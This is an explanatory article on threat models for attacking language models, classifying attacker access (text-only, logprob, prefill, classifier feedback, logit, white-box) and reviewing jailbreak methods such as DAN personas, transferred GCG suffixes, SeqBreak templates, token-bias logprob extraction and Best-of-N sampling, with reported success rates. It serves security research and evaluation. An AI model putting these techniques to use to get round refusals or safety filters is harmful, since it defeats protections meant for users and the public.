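# Access Levels in Attacks on AI Models: Black-Box, Log-Probability, Prefill, Classifier-Feedback, Logit and White-Box Threat Models

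## How language models are attacked and what an attacker can see

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Attackers of language models usually want either text that the developer trained the model to refuse to write or information that the developer keeps private. How far they get depends on their access to the model. A person typing into a chat window sees only the text the model returns. A programmer who pays for a developer interface may also see the probability the model assigned to each word. Anyone who downloads a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can inspect every step of its computation.

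Researchers have long described these positions as "black-box" and "white-box", but the labels are too coarse. Two attacks can both be called "black-box" even though one needs information that the other's target (the model or product under attack) never returns. A comparison between them then reflects differences in access as much as differences between the attacks.

### From prompt to text

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for how well each token in the vocabulary would continue the text, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

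The software can pick the most likely token every time, but it usually draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Because the draw is random, the model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next.

At each step, the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, but the chat user sees only one token. Some interfaces also return more information, typically the logarithm of the probability (the logprob) for the few most likely tokens. This helps an attacker who searches for a weakness by trial and error. If a change of wording raises the chance of a compliant first word from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will almost certainly still refuse, but an attacker who can read the probabilities knows that the change helped.

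A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. A chat template puts special markers around each turn. The system turn holds the developer's instructions, the user turn holds what the person typed, and the assistant turn holds the model's reply. The template ends by opening a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Some interfaces let the user write the first words of that turn, which is called prefill. Developers train models to give the system turn more weight, but all the turns arrive through one input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many security holes in language-model applications to this use of one channel for both data and instructions. It compares the design to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old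 attack that inserts database commands through a web form.

### The model and the system around it

Attackers rarely have direct access to a model unless they have downloaded it. A commercial deployment puts the model behind an interface that determines what users can send and what they get back. The deployment may also include a safety filter, a separate classifier that blocks or flags inputs or outputs. Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, and logs let the provider look for suspicious patterns afterwards and ban the accounts responsible.

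Each of these layers changes what an attacker can see or do without changing the model. Several of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues list restrict the interface, such as by withholding control over temperature, returning fewer probabilities, or capping the total number of requests. They concede that these restrictions also hinder legitimate users. They also warn that filters can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. A refusal may come from the model or from the filter, and the interface need not show an outsider which.

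NIST's glossary defines three attacks that are often mentioned. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with its own trusted instructions. The untrusted text may come from the user or from a third party who planted it in a document that the application retrieves. Model extraction uses queries to recover details of the model, such as its architecture or some of its parameters.

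### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants and what the attacker has to work with. It has four parts.

A threat model starts with the attacker's goal, because an attack that fails at one goal may succeed at another. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals against generative systems into disrupting the service for others, making the system produce wrong or attacker-chosen output, extracting private information, and enabling misuse that the owner has tried to prevent, as jailbreaks do.

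An attacker's knowledge is what they already know about the model's architecture, training data and defences. Their access is what they can send to the model and read from it. An attacker can have much of one and little of the other, though people often confuse the two. For example, someone who has read a detailed technical paper on a model may only be able to reach it through a chat window, while someone who knows nothing about how the developer trained it may receive logprobs with every reply. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2025) orders attacks on language models by access. Its scale starts with the input box of an application or a developer interface, followed by control over documents placed in the model's context, access to the model's internal activations, and finally access to the weights and training data.

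The attacker's budget is the money, time, computing power and, above all, queries available for the attack. A query is one request to the target together with its response. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, uses the usual formal definition of a budget as a maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure.

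Papers report results as an attack success rate, or ASR: the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal under a stated budget and judge. The judge is a person or, more often, another model that marks each response as a success or a failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) writes out a common form for $n$ harmful requests with up to $K$ attempts at each:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge passes at least one of the } K \text{ responses to request } i\right]$$

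This is a fraction of requests, not of responses, and it rises with $K$ even when the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. For an attack that works one time in a hundred, that chance is 1% with a single attempt and about 60% with 90. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) extends the same calculation to 392 attempts and gets 98%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since many attacks use failed attempts to adjust later ones, and some requests are harder than others. The calculation still shows how much of a reported success rate can come from repeated attempts alone.

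Requiring repeated success can also lower the reported success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt only if it succeeds a set number of times, and finds that the rate can drop sharply as this threshold rises from 1 to 10, because prompts that succeeded once by luck no longer count. Two papers can therefore test the same attack on the same model and publish very different rates, both correctly computed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that two attacks using the same number of responses don't take equal effort if one also runs auxiliary models or computes gradients.

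### Where "white-box" and "black-box" came from

The labels became standard in machine learning through work on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a slightly altered picture that the classifier assigns to the wrong class, though the change is often invisible to a person. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers had fooled linear spam filters with similar tricks by 2004, and that in 2013 two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, independently found an effective general method. Both groups used the gradient, which gives the direction of change for every pixel that most raises the score of the wrong class. Most early studies worked in this white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's weights, which are needed to compute the gradient.

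*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) showed that an attacker can fool a hosted classifier without access to its weights. This answered the objection that such attacks were no threat in practice because companies keep the weights of their hosted classifiers private. The attacker could only send inputs to a remote classifier and observe the labels it returned. The attacker used those labels to train a local substitute, now usually called a surrogate model, computed adversarial examples on it with full white-box access, and sent them to the real target. The classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, mislabelled 84.24% of them. Models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) calls this level of access "oracle" access and explains that the method works because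 inputs that mislead the substitute are very likely to mislead the target too. An attack developed on a surrogate and then tried on the target is called a transfer attack.

In that work, "black-box" meant that the attacker could see only labels. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) followed several 2017 papers in defining black-box access more broadly, as being able to submit any input and read the predicted probability of every class. They argued that real services reveal less than this, and divided the setting into three more restricted ones.

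In the query-limited setting, the attacker can read the probabilities but can make only a limited number of queries. One example was Clarifai's image-moderation service, which charged more than \$2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about \$2,400. In the partial-information setting, the service returns scores for only the top few classes, as Google's Cloud Vision service did, and those scores are not necessarily probabilities. In the label-only setting, the service returns no scores. A photo-tagging application, for example, shows only the labels it has chosen, perhaps in order.

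Each restriction forced a different search. With probabilities available, Ilyas and colleagues estimated the gradient that they could not compute. They added small random noise patterns $\delta_i$ to the picture $x$, read off the probability $F$ of the class they wanted, and averaged the patterns with those probabilities as weights:

$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\, F(x+\sigma\delta_i)$$

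Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise and $n$ is the number of queries used for each estimate. Patterns that raise the probability shift the average in their direction. The attacker moves the picture a small step in the direction of the average, keeps it within the permitted distance of the original, and repeats.

That method fails when the wanted class is missing from the top few, because the model returns no score for it. The partial-information attack instead starts with a picture that belongs to the wanted class. It gradually blends in the original picture, adjusting the mixture at each stage to keep the wanted class on the list. When the model returns only labels, the attacker has to estimate a score by randomly disturbing the picture many times, recording how high the wanted label ranks each time, and using the average in place of the probability. Each estimate therefore takes many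 queries.

Ilyas and colleagues tested all three attacks on InceptionV3, a standard image classifier. They used 1,000 random pictures (100 for the label-only attack) and tried to make the classifier assign each one to a randomly chosen wrong class. The partial-information and label-only attackers saw only the top class.

| Setting | What the attacker reads | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
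| Query-limited | Probability of every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | Top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

Success rates were similar in all three settings, but taking away the scores meant the attack needed roughly 230 times as many queries. At Clarifai's price, the median attack would cost about \$28 with full probabilities and about \$6,500 with labels alone. A limit of 100,000 queries, if a defender could enforce it, would have barely affected attackers with full probabilities but would have stopped most attempts with labels alone. The size of this gap reflects the methods of 2018. Later methods need far fewer queries, and Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need under a thousand.

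The three settings also restrict the attacker in two different ways. One limits the number of queries, while the other two limit what the interface returns, and a real service can do both at once. The paper showed that "black-box" already covered several situations that demanded very different amounts of effort from the attacker, five years before debates about jailbreak benchmarks began. The term's meaning continued to broaden. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 such attacks on image classifiers, whose assumptions about the attacker varied widely.

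### NIST's definitions

NIST published the current edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025. Its web page for the document lists no newer edition, but includes a June 2025 note about an error that a future revision may correct.

The taxonomy defines white-box, black-box and gray-box attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has "full knowledge about the ML system", including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the developer's training settings). In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal or no knowledge, and may be able to query the model but knows nothing else about how the developer trained it. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, an attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

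The taxonomy lists access separately, among the attacker's capabilities. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues name four capabilities: control over training data, control over the model, control over outside resources that the model reads, and query access. They add that query access varies in how much control the user has over generation (such as setting the temperature or adding a bias to chosen tokens) and in how much is returned (with or without log probabilities). This is the variation that matters for attacks on language models, and the three labels don't capture it. For classifiers, the taxonomy groups both score-based and decision-based attacks under black-box evasion, although the attacker sees confidence scores or even logits in the first and only the final label in the second. All three of the 2018 settings would also count as black-box evasion.

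The white-box definition also fits language models poorly. Developers who release a model's weights often keep the training data private, and under NIST's wording, an attacker with the weights but not the data has gray-box access. Yet the same document describes open-weight models as offering "ready white-box access". The second usage is more practical, because gradient-based attacks require the weights but not the training data.

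Accounts of earlier attacks also blur the distinction between access levels. Vassilev and colleagues write that Papernot's group trained its substitute models with score-based queries, but the abstract of the 2016 paper describes an attacker who sees only labels.

For language models, it is clearer to define "white-box" and "black-box" by what the attacker can access. White-box access means access to the weights, and therefore to the activations and gradients the attacker can compute from them. Text-only access, the strict sense of "black-box", means that the attacker sends prompts and sees only generated text. An interface that returns logprobs, accepts a prefill or reveals a safety filter's verdict gives more access than text-only but much less than white-box. The term "gray-box" does not specify which of these the attacker had.

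## The capability profile as a set of permissions

A capability profile replaces the labels "black-box" and "white-box" with a list of what an attacker can read from a target, what they can write to it, what they know about it, and what budget they have. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) already defined a threat model partly by the actions and information available to the adversary, and called adversaries stronger or weaker depending on their access to the system and its data. The list is longer for language models because a provider can grant or withhold each permission separately.

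### What the profile contains

Read permissions cover everything the attacker gets back. The main ones are the generated text, visible reasoning (the working some models write out before replying), logprobs, logits, a safety filter's decisions, activations (the intermediate values inside the model) and gradients. Each entry should be specific, because an interface that returns logprobs for only the five most likely tokens gives the attacker much less information than one that returns them for all tokens, and a filter that returns a numerical score gives more than one that only blocks.

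Write permissions cover everything the attacker can set or change: the user turn, the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, a prefill, a token bias (a number added to a chosen token's logit before the software picks the next token), decoding settings such as temperature, and training data.

Prior knowledge is what the attacker knows before the first query. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) divides it into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. None of the attacks in the 83 papers it covers, all on image classifiers, used information about the defence. A capability profile should show this with an empty entry for the defence.

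Unlike the other three parts, the budget consists of amounts. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that research often treats an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent. It argues for adding cost as a further dimension, since real attackers weigh an attack's cost against its benefit to them.

In symbols, a profile is a pair $(C, b)$, where $b$ is the budget and $C$ is the set of everything else:

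$$C = C_{\text{read}} \cup C_{\text{write}} \cup C_{\text{know}}$$

The six access types in common use are then six short lists. The table shows the minimum each one includes.

| Access type | What the attacker reads | What the attacker writes | Component that supplies the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Generated text | User turn | The system as a whole |
| Log-probability | Text and the logprobs of a few likely tokens | User turn | Model |
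| Prefill | Text | User turn and the opening of the reply | Model |
| Classifier-feedback | Text and the filter's decision, category or score | User turn | Safety filter |
| Logit | Text and the raw score of every token | User turn | Model |
| White-box | Text, logprobs, logits, activations and gradients | Every turn, prefill, token bias, decoding settings and the weights themselves | Model |

A real interface can combine several rows, and the rows are not ranked. Some providers also let customers train a model on their own data without releasing its weights. This gives an attacker a write permission from the last row without that row's read permissions.

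### The matching rule

Every attack has a requirement set $R$, the list of permissions without which it cannot run. The attack can run on a target that offers permissions $C$ only if the target offers everything on that list:

$$R \subseteq C$$

The attack must also fit the budget. If it needs 50,000 queries and the provider bans accounts after 1,000, matching permissions do not help.

A match means that the attack can run, but it may still fail. Some attacks have several versions. For example, a search that needs a score for each attempt can read it from logprobs or estimate it by sampling many replies, as the label-only attack on image classifiers did in 2018. The versions differ in their requirement sets and in how many queries they need, so a paper should list them separately.

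Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar rule in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, which compares 20 attacks on 11 models. Under their protocol, any security claim includes the compatibility of attack and target, the query budget, the decoding settings and any second language model that helps the attacker. They argue that an attack success rate describes this whole configuration, not the attack alone.

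Under this rule, if one target offers everything another offers and more, every attack that can run on the second can also run on the first. Researchers who verify security protocols, such as the exchanges that log a user in, have relied on this property for years. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes how Jacomme and Kremer analysed multi-factor authentication under threat models assembled from small capabilities, including malware on a device, phishing, and users who skip a step. They compared protocols by the sets of threat models under which each security property held. If a property holds against an attacker with many capabilities, it also holds against an attacker with only some of them, so software can skip checking many combinations.

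### A partial order

Containment orders some pairs of profiles but not others, so the profiles form a partial order. They would form a ladder only if, for any two profiles, one contained the other.

Suppose target A accepts a prefill but returns no logprobs, while target B returns the five likeliest logprobs but accepts no prefill:

$$C_A = \{\text{text},\ \text{user turn},\ \text{prefill}\}$$

$$C_B = \{\text{text},\ \text{user turn},\ \text{top-5 logprobs}\}$$

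Target A lets the attacker prefill the reply but doesn't return logprobs, while target B returns logprobs but doesn't allow prefill. An attack that writes the opening of the model's reply can therefore run only on A, and a search that keeps whichever rewording raises the logprob of a compliant first word can run only on B. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so which target gives attackers more access depends on the attack. A target with both permissions would rank above A and B, and a text-only target would rank below them, so a diagram of the order would be a diamond.

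A patient attacker can narrow the difference between the two targets. On target A, the attacker can send the same prompt many times and count how often the compliant word comes first. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within about 10% this way takes around 100,000 replies, whereas a single query to target B returns the exact figure if the word is among the top five. On target B, the attacker can ask the model to begin its reply with certain words. The model can decline that request, whereas a prefill puts the words into the reply before the model generates anything.

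The seven read and seven write permissions listed above can be combined into $2^{14}$, or 16,384, possible sets. A ladder that adds one permission per rung includes only 15 of them. Many of the other sets never occur in practice, because some permissions include others, but A and B do occur.

### What an attacker can reproduce

An attacker who can read every logit does not need the provider to return logprobs. The attacker can compute them from the logits $z$:

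$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Fenaux and Kerschbaum turned this kind of relation into a formal order for attacks on image classifiers. In their framework, one source of information dominates another if an efficient procedure can turn the first source's output into the second's. For example, a classifier's scores dominate its labels because the attacker can get the label by picking the class with the highest score. If neither source dominates the other, an attacker with both has a combined source that returns both outputs. The matching rule therefore works only if $C$ includes everything the attacker can derive, not just what the interface returns directly.

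An attacker can derive more from the weights than from any other permission. By running a copy of the model, the attacker can reproduce its text, reasoning, logprobs, logits, activations and gradients, write any prefill, and apply any token bias. Sampled replies will differ from one run to the next, but they come from the same probabilities as the provider's if the attacker uses the same prompt, template and settings.

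White-box access to a model does not include classifier-feedback access when the provider keeps a separate safety filter private, because the filter has its own weights and threshold. An attacker with the model's weights cannot compute the filter's decisions, while an ordinary user of the deployed service learns one each time a request is blocked. The two kinds of access therefore cannot be ranked, and white-box access is not the top of the order.

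A profile therefore has to state access for each component. Each entry becomes a pair of a permission and a component, such as "logprobs from the model" or "blocked-or-allowed signal from the output filter", and the matching rule stays the same. The components can include the document store an application retrieves from, which an attacker may be able to write to without an account on the service.

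Threat models often merge components of the capability profile. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of jailbreaks against AI agents, define a white-box adversary as one with access to model internals or defence information. That definition covers both an attacker who has the weights but knows nothing about the filter and one who knows the filter's threshold but doesn't have the weights, although the two can run quite different attacks. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares attacks using separate columns for access, feedback and the attacker's own resources, but one of its seven categories groups together attacks that use log outputs, scores from an auxiliary classifier, or gradients.

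The profile also needs an entry for the source model, which is the model the developer started from. Many companies fine-tune a public model, or train it further for their own purpose, and keep the result private. *One Leak Away* (2025) lists access to the target and access to the source model in separate columns. For several attacks in its table, the attacker has white-box access to a source model and no access to the target while developing the attack. A single label for such an attack would have to leave out one of the two columns.

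### Hard cases

Editing the conversation history is a separate permission from writing user turns. Many developer interfaces keep no memory between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time, and an attacker can include an earlier assistant turn that the model did not generate. Consumer chat sites usually store the conversation and accept only new user turns. Writing earlier assistant turns also differs from prefill. In the chat template, the invented turn is closed and a new user turn follows it, whereas a prefilled turn stays open for the model to continue. An interface can allow one and forbid the other, so the profile needs an entry for each.

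Visible reasoning deserves its own entry in the profile, separate from other text output, because it can help an attacker tell a refusal from a real lack of ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the same benefit for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, although their scheme places raw reasoning under black-box access. The entry should also specify whether the attacker sees the reasoning itself or a summary, since a summary may be the output of a second model.

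Token bias is a write permission, but it can reveal information. Suppose that the software always picks the token with the highest score. The attacker adds a bias to one chosen token and looks for the smallest value, $\beta$, that makes it win. That value is the gap between the chosen token's logit and the usual winner's. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) explains how to convert the gap into a logprob if the interface also returns the logprob of the likeliest token:

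$$\log p_{\text{chosen}} = \log p_{\text{top}} - \beta$$

The paper prints a plus sign, which is correct only if $\beta$ is treated as negative. The attacker can halve the range of possible values with each query, so finding $\beta$ to within 0.01 in a range of 40 takes about 12 queries. An interface that returns a single logprob can thus reveal the logprob of any token the attacker chooses. Withholding that logprob would not fully solve the problem, because $\beta$ alone shows how much less likely the chosen token is than the most likely one. Verma and colleagues single out this parameter for the same reason. Permissions also have to be judged together, because an attacker who can both bias tokens and see the text can get a signal that neither permission provides alone.

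A known system prompt belongs under prior knowledge. An attacker who has read a leaked system prompt can reproduce the deployment more faithfully on a surrogate model, but cannot change the original prompt. Charnock and colleagues also list the system prompt under information about the model instead of access to it. Knowledge can also come from the attack itself. *Better Language Model Inversion* uses logprobs to recover a hidden prompt. A prompt recovered this way does not belong in the starting profile, and the queries needed to recover it count against the budget.

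Permission to write the system prompt is far more powerful than knowledge of it. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that depend on the developer message, a slot OpenAI introduced in late 2024 for instructions that developers had previously put in the system turn. Paying API users can write to this slot, but people typing into a chat window cannot. Zhang and colleagues report that around May 2025, OpenAI's models rejected almost all of their prompts in the system slot but complied much more often when the same prompts were in the developer slot. By September 2025, the two slots worked about equally well. A profile of a commercial service therefore needs a date, because the usefulness of a permission can change while its name stays the same.

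An open-weight model served behind a filter combines two levels of access. The attacker has white-box access to the model and at most a blocked-or-allowed signal from the filter. Calling the whole system "white-box" would wrongly suggest that the attacker can compute the filter's decisions, while calling it "black-box" would ignore what the attacker can learn from the weights. A text-only attacker often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or the filter, but an attacker with the weights can run the same prompt locally several times. If the local copy keeps answering while the service keeps refusing, the cause is probably the filter or a hidden system prompt. This comparison works only for prompts the attacker has already sent to the service.

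### The case for three levels

A list of this kind is long, and readers and regulators can understand a three-level scale more quickly. Charnock and colleagues group a detailed list of access methods into three levels, each of which also sets how much information evaluators receive and how long they have. They do so because the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. They match their levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. For negotiations between a company and an evaluator, a shared default is probably worth some loss of detail.

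A short scale also suits conservative evaluation, in which the tester assumes a strong attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) uses three settings and grants the attacker plenty of computing power in all of them, because it tests whether defences can be broken at all, not how much effort that takes. A defence that withstood every attacker with the weights would also withstand attackers with only logprobs, so it would not need a separate test against them.

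That reasoning fails when permissions belong to different components, since an evaluation with full access to the model may reveal nothing about the filter. It also assumes that the tester has found the best attack at the strongest access level. Published success rates don't always rise with access. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, an attack with access only to labels fooled undefended classifiers 99.49% of the time, while one with access to the parameters fooled them 97.1% of the time. The attacks altered the images in different ways and under different limits, so the figures do not show that labels are more useful than parameters. Still, a tester cannot treat the success rate of a single white-box attack as a ceiling for attackers with less access.

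The middle level loses the most. Researchers use "grey-box" for attackers who have almost nothing in common:

- In Hong and colleagues' definitions, a grey-box attacker receives limited signals such as log probabilities.
- *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) gives its grey-box attacker no extra output at all. This attacker knows the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the training set, and has a separate sample of similar data.
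- Zhang and colleagues use the term for methods that query the target while building the attack, even if they see only text.

Under the matching rule, an attack built for one of these attackers may be impossible for the other two. Hong and colleagues' taxonomy has only two top-level branches, so they file attacks on decoding settings under black-box attacks even though they describe them as grey-box.

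Grouping capabilities into levels can even place a more useful capability below a less useful one. Charnock and colleagues' table lists the ability to switch off the safety classifiers under black-box access and the ability to view the classifiers' responses under grey-box access. This makes sense for an evaluator, because a company can switch off a filter for a trusted tester without revealing how it works. For an attacker, though, switching off the filter would usually be far more useful than seeing its responses. The same table lists logits and activations under grey-box access, but the second of the paper's three proposed levels, which it describes as grey-box, includes only logprobs. An evaluator promised "grey-box access" would therefore still have to ask whether it includes logits.

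Charnock and colleagues seem aware of these limits. They write that companies need not offer the same level on every dimension and recommend using the taxonomy as a menu. A three-level label works well as a heading for a list of permissions, but anyone who needs to know whether a particular attack will run still needs the list.

### Entry points as an alternative

Verma and colleagues organise their threat model by five attacker entry points, ranging from the application's input box to the training process. They give a table of capabilities for each and note that expertise and resources typically increase along this range.

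This arrangement shows a defender which part of the system to protect, and it includes attacks that the six named access types leave out, such as planting a false document for an application to retrieve. It also helps in choosing testers. Verma and colleagues suggest that journalists, ethicists and lawyers can test the input box, while attacks through the developer interface require people who can program.

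The scale is less precise as a description of access. A single entry point, the developer interface, covers temperature, token bias, stored embeddings (numerical representations of text) and proxy models, along with any probabilities the attacker can extract. Targets A and B from the earlier example would both fall there, although they allow different attacks. The order of the entry points also implies a ranking, but a later entry point does not always include the access given by an earlier one. Data in the model's context comes after the developer interface on the scale, but someone who edits a web page that an application will later read may have no access to the interface and may never see the model's reply.

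Verma and colleagues separate planning an attack from carrying it out, and classify each attack by the highest access that either phase requires. For example, an expensive search for an adversarial prompt may need a model's internals during planning but only a text box afterwards. This classification is cautious about what the attacker needs, but it doesn't record which model supplied the internals, which often decides whether the attack is feasible. If the search has to run on the target itself, a provider can stop it by keeping the weights private. If it can run on a surrogate that anyone can download, the requirement set for the target contains only the user turn and, to check the result, the generated text.

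## Text-only black-box access

Any provider that offers a chatbot has to let users send prompts and read replies, so most attackers start with at least text-only access. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) uses "black-box" to mean only this level of access. Text-only attackers can still differ greatly in how many queries they can make and what they know beforehand.

### Three query budgets

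Some attackers get no queries before the final attempt. The provider may ban accounts at the first suspicious request, or the attacker may be preparing for a model that its developer has not yet deployed. *One Leak Away* calls this "no-box" access. The attacker has to finish the prompt before seeing any reply from the target.

More often, prices, rate limits and the risk of a ban limit how many queries an attacker can make. The attacker can now learn from refusals, but an attacker who learns little from each reply will run out of queries.

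An attacker has effectively unlimited queries where monitoring is weak or new accounts are cheap, and can repeat an attempt thousands of times. Whether a query budget counts as unlimited depends on how many queries the attack needs.

A paper that states a query budget should also specify whether it applies to each request or to the whole benchmark. A budget of 10,000 queries per harmful request on a benchmark of 159 requests allows up to 1.59 million queries in total, but an attacker who wants one answer would use at most 10,000.

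### What missing scores cost

Without logprobs, an attacker has to estimate probabilities by counting replies. If an output has probability $p$ and the replies are independent, the number of replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Observing an output with probability 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 samples. An attacker who stops after a few hundred will probably have seen only refusals, and so cannot tell whether a change of wording helped.

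Measuring a probability takes more samples than seeing an output once. For a margin of error $d$ at 95% confidence, the usual formula is

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Estimating a probability near 0.01 to within 0.002 takes about 9,500 samples. Measuring the difference between two prompts' probabilities with the same precision takes about 19,000 replies to each prompt, because both estimates are uncertain. A search that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the better prompt each time is therefore usually impractical without logprobs, though it takes relatively few queries with them.

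Successful text-only attacks mostly avoid measuring probabilities. Some keep trying until one reply succeeds. Others use the wording of a refusal as a clue, or get their scores from a different model.

### Human trial and error

In the oldest method, a person types a prompt, reads the reply and tries another prompt. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) counts hand-written jailbreaks as black-box attacks because their writers work from the target's inputs and outputs. The person can use everything in the reply, including a partial answer or the stated reason for a refusal, but can try only a few prompts an hour.

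Once someone publishes a successful prompt, others can copy it without making any queries of their own. DAN, a family of prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character, spread this way. A published prompt is static, though, and developers can train against it.

Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to six models and scored the replies with the classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. They counted a request as successful if any attempt within the query budget succeeded. They also repeated each request without an attack as many times as the budget allowed. The table gives some of their success rates in per cent.

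| Attack | Queries per request | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 58 | 4 | 16 | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| DAN persona | 5 | 95 | 8 | 57 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain request | 15 | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG, transferred | 15 | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| Plain request | 36 | 94 | 9 | 26 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| SeqBreak template | 36 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 60 |
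| Plain request | 80 | 98 | 9 | 27 | 67 | 11 | 9 |
| TAP | 80 | 75 | 34 | 33 | 78 | 36 | 17 |

On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the DAN persona prompt was less effective than making the request directly. Luo and Han suggest this is because newer safety training covers fixed personas. Some fixed prompts still work, such as SeqBreak, a template that disguises the request. It succeeded on 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4 without using the target's replies to write the next prompt, so knowing a good template in advance helped more than feedback from the target.

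### Repeated sampling

Best-of-N attacks send many random variants of a request and stop at the first success. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of each request and had GPT-4o grade the reply. Failed attempts don't influence later ones. The attacker's own judge decides whether each reply is a success, and the attack uses no other information from the model, so it doesn't need logprobs.

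The attack tried up to 10,000 variants of each of 159 HarmBench requests, and succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 variants, the success rates were 50% and 41%, and the GPT-4o run cost \$9. When each request was sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unmodified, 0.6% succeeded. These rates are more reliable than most, because people reviewed every reply that the grader had marked as a success. However, they are weak evidence about current models, because the models tested are from 2024.

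The attack also used slightly more than text-only access. Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to 1, switched off the optional safety filter in Google's Gemini interface, and tuned the system prompt for Cygnet, a hardened commercial model. They justify switching off the filter by noting that a real attacker would do the same. That is reasonable for customers of that interface, but someone using a chat window may not be able to change any of these settings.

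Repeating an attack helps only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) identifies two possible sources of difference: randomness in the prompt, and randomness in the target or its defence. If the model always picks the most likely token and the prompt never changes, every reply should be the same. Hughes and colleagues found that repeating a plain text request 500 times at temperature 0 achieved very little. With the temperature at 1, they found that 500 random variants succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as 500 plain repeats, depending on the model. But when they sent a successful variant again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so many successes depended partly on chance.

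When the attempts do differ, researchers can calculate the success rate for smaller budgets from one large run. If $k$ of $M$ stored replies to a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them includes a success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

*Depth, Not Breadth* calculates the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, then averages it over requests. If one of 100 stored replies is a success, ten attempts drawn from them have a 10% chance of including it. The formula is exact for the stored replies however they were produced, but it predicts an attacker's success rate only if each reply came from a new attempt.

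Requests differ in difficulty, so a success rate at one number of attempts can't be converted to another with the simple formula for independent attempts. In Luo and Han's tests on GPT-4o, five plain repeats succeeded on 7% of requests. If every request had been equally hard, 80 repeats would have succeeded on about 69%, but the actual figure was 11%. A few requests were easy, and most had a far lower chance of success than the average implies.

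Hughes and colleagues instead fitted the curve $-\ln(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$ to their results, with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model. When they used the first 1,000 text attempts to predict the rate at 10,000, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

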